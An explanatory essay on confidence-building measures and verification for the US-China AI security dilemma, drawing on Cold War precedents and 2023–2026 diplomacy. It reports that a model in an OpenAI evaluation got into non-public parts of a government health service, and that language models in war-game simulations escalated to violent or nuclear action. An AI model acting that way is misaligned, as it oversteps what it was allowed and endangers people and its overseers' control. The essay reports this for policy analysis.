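# Confidence-building measures and verification as remedies for the AI security dilemma

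## Why AI can set off a security dilemma, and what has eased earlier ones

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so both arm even though neither wants to attack. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain arms races and wars between states that would have preferred peace. It now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about the United States and China, which lead in developing it. A government that fears what a rival might do with more capable AI has a reason to speed up its own programme, and that gives the rival reason for alarm.

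Cold War governments tried two kinds of remedy, confidence-building measures (CBMs) and verification. CBMs are steps, such as notifications, hotlines and shared rules of conduct, that lower the risk of misunderstanding and accidental war without limiting arms. Verification means gathering evidence of whether another party is keeping a rule, rather than relying on its word.

### How the spiral works

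*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the standard account. It starts from the fact that no authority above states can make and enforce law. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but the means a state uses to protect itself can also threaten other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

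A government that knows its aims are peaceful tends to assume that others know it too, which makes the security dilemma worse. When a rival responds to its weapons by arming, the government concludes that only an aggressor would object to purely defensive weapons, and it arms further. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, telling the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Bible's words about the guilty who flee when no man pursues.

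Jervis models the problem on Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat best if they all stay to trap the stag, but each may run off after a rabbit for fear that the others will. Invented numbers illustrate the problem for two states, A and B, that must each choose between restraint and arming without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B arms |
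|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. On average, restraint is then worth 4p to A, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better for A only if p is above two thirds. If A is 60 per cent sure that B will hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so A arms. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2 each instead of the 4 each that mutual restraint would have given them.

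The worse it would be for A to hold back while B arms, the surer A must be that B will hold back too. If that outcome is a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0, A must be almost 90 per cent sure before restraint makes sense. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited in this way drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

All of this assumes that neither state wants to dominate the other. If A would rather arm against a restrained B than share restraint (a payoff of 5 instead of the earlier 3), then in a single round A does better by arming whatever B does, and reassurance about B's intentions doesn't change that. That game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation in it depends on the players expecting to meet again many times. Mistaking either game for the other can do serious harm. Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s, which would have suited an insecure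 Germany but was ruinous with one that wanted to expand. Much of the disagreement about AI diplomacy is about which game the United States and China are playing.

Jervis argues that two conditions make the security dilemma more severe. The first is that offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Waiting is then risky, and even a contented state may strike first. The second is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so peaceful states and aggressors buy the same weapons. A tank, unlike a fortress, can spearhead an invasion as well as help to stop one. Jervis calls a world with both conditions "doubly dangerous" and finds the closest match in Europe before 1914. Military planners there believed that the attacker had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the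 belief had already pushed each power to try to mobilise before the others.

### Why AI fits the pattern

AI comes very close to meeting the condition that preparations for defence and attack look alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out critics' objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy and is digital and hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a photograph of a data centre does not reveal what the models inside can do. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them in a rival's military networks.

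AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put it. They add that even direct tests of AI systems are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems, disagree about who is ahead, and each go into a war expecting to win. (The chips that train and run the models are physical objects, and proposals for monitoring AI development mostly start from that fact.)

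Whether AI favours the attacker is much less clear. Rendall and colleagues list reasons for worry, including that AI might help to design new biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Under nuclear deterrence, such a defence counts as offensive in Jervis's scheme, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) devised them. Others expect spies to erode any lead. If the sceptics are right, the physical danger is smaller than it looks, but the dilemma could still operate. Even a false belief that attackers have the advantage is enough to make states quick to act, as Europe in 1914 shows.

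The most powerful fear is that a rival will gain an irreversible lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this as a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but worry that foreign governments may believe in it anyway and may attack the United States before it gains one. In the numerical example, this belief turns the 0 into a −6, or something far worse, and pushes the confidence that restraint requires towards certainty.

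Rendall and colleagues question whether an AI race is already under way, and think the story of one comes mainly from the American side. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They warn that talk of a race could start one if Beijing came to believe it. This is a reasonable reading of public behaviour, but it cannot settle much about secret programmes, and the dilemma is severe because AI is hard to observe from outside.

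Their paper also warns that competitors who skimp on safety to stay ahead might lose control of the AI, a danger with no counterpart in earlier arms races. In principle, this danger should encourage restraint, because it makes mutual arming less attractive. If the value of mutual arming falls from 2 to 1 in the original table, A needs to be only 50 per cent sure that B will cooperate, down from 67 per cent. But leaders would have to believe in the danger and fear it more than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

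### What a rival has reason to believe

A peaceful state has difficulty proving that it is peaceful because an aggressor would say the same things. A statement that a state can make without giving anything up, and that a hostile state would make just as readily, is called cheap talk. Patell and Guest consider private diplomatic assurances cheap talk, though they think sustained talks still carry a little information and provide the setting for firmer commitments. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take, so others can learn something about a state's aims from it.

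Spending a lot of money does not by itself make a signal costly in this sense. Made-up figures help illustrate Patell and Guest's argument. Suppose the United States is close to a decisive lead and wants to prevent an attack that would cost it 5. A peaceful United States would pay up to 5 to avoid the attack. A United States that meant to dominate the world, and valued that at 10, would pay up to 15, because the attack would also stop it from achieving dominance. The aggressive state could therefore match whatever the peaceful one spent.

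Penalties that fall only on a state that breaks its word are more promising. A public pledge works partly this way, since breaking it damages a state's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power might not care. Patell and Guest therefore consider a kind of escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. They call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today. Intentions also change as leaders change and power shifts, so a sincere signal now may be a poor guide to what a later government will do. Patell and Guest remain hopeful because real rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, and what it would do with it. With that much doubt, partial reassurance might be enough to keep rivals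 from attacking. That seems plausible, but it rests on formal models and argument, and nobody knows how much reassurance a real government would need.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state could send a signal that requires less sacrifice by sharing research on how to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By Patell and Guest's standard, this is weak evidence of good intentions. Even a hostile state would have reason to share the research, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. The stronger reason to share it is that doing so makes an accident less likely.

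CBMs such as hotlines are meant to keep states from mistaking a test for an attack, or a collision for an act of war. States can set them up without limiting the weapons they build. Verification requires a rule that states can be checked against. In the example, it raises p, A's confidence that B is holding back. It also makes the worst outcome less bad for A, because A finds out early that B has started to arm. Jervis made this case for inspection in 1978, but cautioned that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

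### Four Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive while nuclear forces stood on alert. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. Its first serious use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to investigate an attack on a US ship, the *Liberty*, and not to join the fighting. The hotline sped up messages but could not make them more truthful. It could still help because neither side wanted to start a war by accident.

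The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 has left a fuller record. Through the 1960s, Soviet and American crews had buzzed and bumped one another and staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts how a Soviet bomber making close passes over the carrier *Essex* in May 1968 crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board. The agreement told commanders to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks, and required advance notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, but it did not take ships or weapons away from either side. The two navies also had to meet every year to review compliance.

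According to Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures are round, and he takes them from a 2009 article by another retired officer. It is also unclear whether the agreement caused the drop. The second round of talks ended days before Richard Nixon's Moscow summit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, so relations were already warming. The same account lists American involvement in Vietnam, which was ending, among the causes of the incidents.

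Better evidence comes from the years when relations were bad. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo records no serious incident. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around one ship, the USS *Harlan County*. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, Winkler (2022) writes that the Pentagon considered postponing that year's review, but a legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow. In September 1983 Soviet ships harassed the vessels searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner that the Soviet Union had shot down. The Americans protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to the US Pacific Fleet commander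 quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

The agreement had gaps. It excluded encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. It also did not prevent a Russian jet from passing an estimated 30 feet from the destroyer *Donald Cook* in April 2016, though Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that the two navies reaffirmed the pact that June. Pedrozo himself opposed a similar agreement with China. Most of the harassment that worried him came from civilian and law-enforcement vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. An agreement between armed forces about AI would have a similar gap, since private companies build the leading American models.

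*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that modest bilateral agreements to announce missile launches in advance tend to last. The paper appeared when the United States and Russia had no arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

In Europe, governments worried that an army might disguise an invasion as an exercise. The Helsinki Final Act, signed by 35 states in August 1975, called for at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and no state had a right to inspect. The Soviet Union held its huge Zapad-81 exercise in September 1981, during turmoil in neighbouring Poland. Its advance notice left out the number of troops, and Western governments could do little except complain.

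The Stockholm Document of September 1986 dealt with that weakness. It lowered the notification threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days, and made observers compulsory at the larger exercises. It also let any signatory demand an inspection on the territory of another, which had to accept up to three a year. American inspectors went to a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The document still did not limit the size of any army, so it was a CBM, but one with verification. It was also closer to a costly signal than anything in the Helsinki text, because admitting foreign officers at short notice would hurt a government planning a surprise attack much more than one with no such plan. It is hard to say how much the inspections achieved on their own, since Mikhail Gorbachev was changing many Soviet policies at the time. The inspectors were also looking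 for soldiers and tanks, which are much easier to recognise and count than the abilities of an AI model.

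## The case for confidence-building measures

The Cold War agreements rested on both sides' fear of a war that neither had chosen. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of CNAS apply the same reasoning to military AI. Rivals may accept that they could one day fight, but each would want a war to start by deliberate decision, not through a malfunction or a misunderstanding. That gives them something to cooperate on while they compete. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), CNAS's transcript of a panel that March, Horowitz pointed out that the United States had both cooperated and competed during the Cold War.

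Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown. Military spending on AI was still modest in 2021, and they saw armed forces adopting it much as they had adopted computers. They did not expect any military to give up AI altogether, and CBMs do not require that, which also limits what they can do. If a government fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI, a hotline between them does not reduce that danger.

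States also have a reason to start early. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that until states have fought with a new technology, they cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. For instance, a government may not know whether a rival would treat the loss of a drone as seriously as the loss of a pilot. By discussing such questions, both sides could learn some of what they would otherwise learn in a crisis. But Horowitz and colleagues warn that Cold War measures are unlikely to succeed unless governments adapt them to present conditions.

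### Three sources of risk

Horowitz and Scharre see danger in AI's broad effects on warfare, in the limits of machine learning, and in the use of AI for particular missions.

One broad effect of AI is to speed up combat. If a rival's machines can act faster than people can think, a military may feel that it has to remove its own people from decisions, even if it would prefer to keep them involved. A stray shot could then set off a chain of machine responses before any officer could stop it. Chinese writers call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". AI also makes military strength depend more on software, which rivals find harder to judge, although better intelligence tools might offset this.

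Machine learning software tends to fail when it meets something unlike the examples it learned from, and nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks with which to train a warning system. A sailor can also make sense of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, which no AI system could do in 2021. Language models have since become far better at following loose instructions, but their behaviour in a crisis may still be hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes 2024 simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers, with choices that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer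 models in 2025. These simulations cannot show how often such escalation would happen in a real chain of command, where people and procedures stand between a model's advice and a weapon.

Haste makes failures more likely and creates a small security dilemma of its own. A military that suspects its rival of fielding untested systems has a reason to cut short its own tests. Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety and think similar pressure may have hurried poison gas into use in the First World War.

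Nuclear operations are the clearest example of a mission where even a rare error could be catastrophic. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to make the same judgement.

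### Dialogue and shared norms

In Track II dialogues, academics and other experts from rival countries meet without representing their governments. States only have to let them attend. The meetings can correct false ideas about how the other side thinks about the technology. Scharre told the CNAS panel that in nearly two years of talks with Chinese military experts, he had found many more similarities than differences. Law and ethics mattered less to them than to Americans, but they cared deeply about keeping human control. This counts against the idea, which he often heard in the United States, that adversaries would be unconstrained. But the experts who attend do not decide what their countries' forces deploy.

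In direct talks between militaries, officers could explain how an autonomous vehicle will behave before they send it into a disputed area, and ask about the other side's plans for automating its nuclear forces. A rival would then be less likely to mistake a patrol for the start of an attack. Officers can also speak more freely in private because they have less need to look tough for an audience at home. Horowitz and Scharre admit that distrust makes such talks harder to hold as well as more necessary.

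States can also publish principles for their own use of AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020, or negotiate a joint code of conduct, to keep rivals from assuming that there are no limits on how AI may be used. Most of this commits states to little, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that principles are not credible if a state's conduct contradicts them. They see some domestic value in such principles, because officials who want more caution can cite them in internal arguments. A code that led a state to hold back weapons would be riskier, because a rival that cheated could gain an advantage. Democracies might suffer most, since they are often more likely to comply with what they sign. States may therefore prefer an informal code that doesn't require such restraint.

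A government can also moderate its public statements without another state's cooperation. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that states stop declaring an "AI arms race" and stop describing their systems as a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues also warned against declaring an arms race. This restraint is difficult because a state also wants to look strong enough to deter an attack.

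### Openness about testing

Four of the measures in the CNAS report are meant to reduce the fear that a rival is rushing untested weapons into service. Leaders can publicly insist on thorough testing. They can also publish their testing procedures without giving details of particular weapons, agree on international testing standards, and let civilian scientists work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet scientists cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975.

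For confidence-building measures to work, a rival only needs to know whether the other side is rushing, which is easier to signal than peaceful intentions. A commitment to testing reveals little about a state's aims, because peaceful and aggressive states both want weapons that work. Spending on testing staff and facilities is better evidence that a state isn't rushing than a speech is, and Horowitz and Scharre say that public statements would carry more weight alongside such investment.

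Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a state that learns to test its weapons well will have more reliable weapons, which its rivals may not welcome. They suggest sharing only general information about how the testing bureaucracy works. Before sharing more, each government has to decide whether it is more afraid of a rival's accidents or of the rival having more reliable weapons.

Openness could also expose weaknesses. A list of the conditions in which a drone fails to recognise its target would help anyone trying to defeat it. Horowitz regards how much to disclose as a key question for every CBM on AI, and expects the United States to be especially cautious because it fears that China will overtake it. A state could avoid most of the danger by publishing its procedures and keeping the results secret, but its rival would then have much less to check.

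### An agreement on incidents

The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. States would adopt rules for how their autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other forces. They could also give notice of deployments in disputed areas and set up a way to consult, possibly a hotline, when something goes wrong. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old rules for wartime encounters at sea, which governed captains who were out of contact with their governments for long periods. Foreign officers can observe whether an autonomous vessel keeps its distance without seeing its code.

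A hypothetical case shows what the agreement might change. State A sends an uncrewed patrol boat into waters that B also claims. The boat loses contact with its operators, and a navigation fault turns it towards one of B's frigates. The boat is two nautical miles away and closing at 20 knots, so the frigate's captain has six minutes to act. Without an agreement, the captain has nobody to call and does not know whether anyone is steering the boat, whether it carries explosives, or how close A's boats normally come. The captain sinks the boat. A's commanders know only that B has destroyed one of their vessels in waters they regard as their own, and they must judge whether B's government ordered it.

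Now suppose A had given notice of the patrol, and both states had agreed on a minimum distance of one mile and a radio signal for boats that have lost contact. The captain hears the signal, sees that the boat will come within a mile, and calls A on the agreed hotline. A's duty officer confirms the fault, says the boat cannot be recalled, and asks the frigate to move aside. If the captain still has to sink the boat, A at least knows why.

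A hostile state could stage the same scene and make the same excuse, so neither the phone call nor the agreement proves that the fault was real. But the captain does not need to decide whether to believe A, because moving aside is sensible either way. If A's boats keep developing faults beside B's warships, B can raise the pattern at the next meeting.

When an autonomous weapon kills people by mistake, its owner may be unable to explain the failure or promise that it will not recur. Fujimoto and Benz think this would badly damage trust, and they conclude that governments must agree on ways to communicate before they deploy such weapons. Horowitz accepts that states will always be somewhat unsure how autonomous a rival's system is, and that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident. He sees that difficulty as a reason for the agreement, but expects the agreement to work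 best in peacetime.

States also need a reason to keep the rules when breaking them would help. In the First World War, submarines could comply with prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the rules collapsed. Horowitz and Scharre therefore look for self-enforcing rules. If every state announced that its autonomous vessels would fire only when fired upon, no state would gain by shooting first. This would still depend on the vessels correctly detecting when they were under attack.

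The record of similar agreements in Asia is mixed. The United States and China signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters continued. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent the fighting of 2020. But both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

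### Markings and off-limits areas

Militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals, so that a rival does not mistake a machine's manoeuvre for a human decision. But a state could mark its systems falsely. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, the other pilot can see them, but no one can tell from a light that means "autonomous" whether software is really in control. Horowitz and Scharre largely concede this. They say that markings would help only if states had strong reasons to be truthful, and that a signal which rivals trusted but misunderstood could be worse than no signal. Many systems also switch between modes, and even their own operators have sometimes misunderstood what a machine was doing.

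States could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route, where a chance encounter might look like an incursion. Two states often claim the places that most need such a rule, and a government may fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim. The idea is more promising where the parties already agree that an area is disputed and have other arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

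### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers could agree that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack has killed the country's leaders. The agreement would also keep a computer's false alarm from leading directly to a launch, and might reassure a rival who feared that.

But some governments may want a dead hand. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic one, known as Perimeter, because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. A state with that fear might be quicker to launch on a doubtful warning if it gave up automatic retaliation. It could also refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre reply that cheating would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if they already kept people in charge. For the same reason, however, the pledge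 would change little in the states that sign it.

Scharre called it a "bare minimum" at the CNAS panel and doubted that states that could not agree on this would agree on anything harder. When asked how anyone could verify such a promise, Horowitz said verification would be extremely tricky but a declaration could still be valuable. He compared it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. He conceded that this may have made violations more likely, but said the treaty has helped establish a strong norm against the weapons.

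By 2026 the United States and China had both endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and Horowitz was asking which states would find it hardest to accept. He predicts that the more confident a government is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less it gains from risky automation. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan therefore have more reason to automate. If he is right, the states that can most easily make the pledge are those least likely to automate without it. There is very little evidence yet of how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces.

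The last measure on the 2021 list is a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed submarines, bombers and other launch platforms that are meant to return to base. A crew can stop a launch if the software fails or an intruder takes over the controls. Such a ban is close to arms control, but Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a platform, and it is easier for states to give up a weapon before they have it. Russian officials had, however, talked about an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

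### From weapons to general-purpose models

Most of these measures concern ships, aircraft and missiles under military command. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on CBMs for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) records the results. Because private companies build most of these models, the participants looked for measures that both companies and governments could carry out.

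| Measure | What the parties would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Ask who, or what, caused an escalation | A rival may not answer |
| Incident sharing | Report failures and misuse to one another | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model and system cards | Publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Label AI-made text, images and video | Forgers can remove labels or add false ones |
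| Joint red teaming | Probe a model together for dangerous abilities | Export laws restrict some information about weapons |
| Table-top exercises | Rehearse the response to an imagined crisis | Distrustful states find them hard to arrange |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Exchange safety tests and examples of requests a model should refuse | Refusals cover only known dangers |

AI can also lead governments to mistake faked messages for real ones. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Watermarks and hotlines could help a government find out whether such a message is real. Governments could also promise to label any AI-made material they use in diplomacy, though an agreed label would not stop a determined forger.

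A hotline failed in February 2023, when the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Shoker and colleagues cite some researchers who thought that Chinese officers saw CBMs as a way to make provocative American behaviour seem normal, and another who thought that nobody wanted to take the blame for a mistake. The workshop proposed first building a common view of the risks through joint exercises and incident reports.

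The participants were more optimistic than Horowitz and Scharre about sharing safety work. They argued that safety research is largely separate from capabilities research, so companies can publish the first and keep the second private. This is plausible for a chatbot that has to refuse questions about bomb-making, but much less convincing for a weapon, because a drone that reliably hits the right target is both safer and more dangerous to the enemy.

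### Newer arguments for talking

Some authors now treat CBMs as a step towards firmer agreements. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) pairs regular dialogue between competitors with bans on a few clearly defined military uses that states could verify. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge Washington to seek an AI deal with Beijing rather than default to confrontation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration in which the United States and China promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or financial systems. Other states would join later.

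It is uncertain whether small agreements lead to larger ones. Horowitz and Scharre hoped they would, but warned that a vague code of conduct might reduce the momentum for more specific agreements. They also noted that talks on cyberspace had split into competing forums without much success, partly because it was unclear whether the major powers wanted the same things.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, still makes the more modest case. He thinks the danger is greatest early on, when militaries are most likely to trust AI too much. He repeats the 2021 report's caveat that CBMs are no panacea, and says even the Incidents at Sea Agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He thinks the easiest measures to agree on may be sharing technology or advice that makes a rival's AI safer without making it more powerful, much as Washington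 told Moscow about the locks on nuclear weapons, though he says it is still unclear how this could work technically.

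## What states have agreed since 2023, and why sceptics discount it

Between 2023 and 2026, governments adopted versions of several measures on Horowitz and Scharre's list, including principles for military AI, a statement on human control of nuclear weapons and a line of contact for AI incidents. None of these agreements limits what a state may build or gives other states a right to inspect anything.

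| Date | Agreement | Who joined | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 58 states by late 2024, including the US but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training and oversight |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement, Lima | US and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration | 35 of the 85 states present, but not the US or China | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons |
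| September 2026 | Trump-Xi agreement, Washington | US and China | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump-Xi understanding, Shenzhen | US and China, on the American account only | Human involvement in major military actions |

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and published a revised text with ten measures that November. These call on states to check that their AI weapons comply with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and train the people who operate the systems. They also call on states to test each system for clearly defined uses and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. About 30 states had joined by the start of November 2023, and the State Department's list reached 58 a year later. China is not on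 that list, though some accounts name it as a signatory, probably because it joined a separate, vaguer call to action at the Hague summit.

The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to make their commitment public and to keep discussing the subject, but they do not have to show anyone test results or legal reviews. An outsider could find out whether a government has a testing policy, but not whether its navy followed that policy before deploying a particular drone.

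The February text also included a clause calling for states to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November text omits it. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022, so the clause added no new commitment for them. Removing it may have made the declaration easier for other governments to sign, but it left the text with no provision on nuclear weapons. The clause returned in the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 states endorsed at a second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. China was not among them.

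The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew far fewer signatures. The United States, which had backed the documents from The Hague and Seoul, did not sign, and neither did China. The text was again non-binding, and its request that states share information about how they oversee military AI applied only where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries stayed free. He may have meant the phrase loosely, but a literal prisoner's dilemma is the harder of Jervis's two games, in which reassurance about a rival's intentions is not enough to produce restraint.

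### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese protested American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for rules. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no commitments.

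No second round of talks took place before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, and the public record does not establish why. One possible reason is that US officials had said before the first round that they would not negotiate over technology controls, which were China's main complaint. The American election in November 2024 also left little time.

Biden and Xi Jinping made one specific commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same commitment. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but that phrase rules out very little.

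The Lima wording is narrower than the clause dropped from the Political Declaration. That clause covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. Under the Lima statement, a government could let an AI system judge whether missiles were on their way, as long as a person gave the order to launch. The system could still give that person a false alarm like Petrov's at its highest confidence level. Foreign governments also cannot observe how a launch order is made, so each side has to take the other's word.

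### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, his second meeting with Donald Trump that year. Trade negotiators had prepared the agreement on AI. At economic talks shortly before the visit, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

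After the visit, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. China confirmed both. Its foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments described the dialogue differently from the start. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but Chinese officials kept calling it AI. They also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit communiqués, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing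 to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had published details of who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what the other side should do after a warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said only that each government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

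An accident that OpenAI disclosed shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers, with no sign of whether a person had ordered it. OpenAI would have had to notice the problem and tell Washington, which would then have had to decide whether an intrusion that apparently exposed no patient records was serious enough to report. If Washington had stayed silent and Beijing had found the intrusion first, Beijing could have taken the silence as a sign of guilt. Christopher LaRoche similarly argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared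 criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later the two governments had not announced a date for a session of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the official Chinese one mentions any session.

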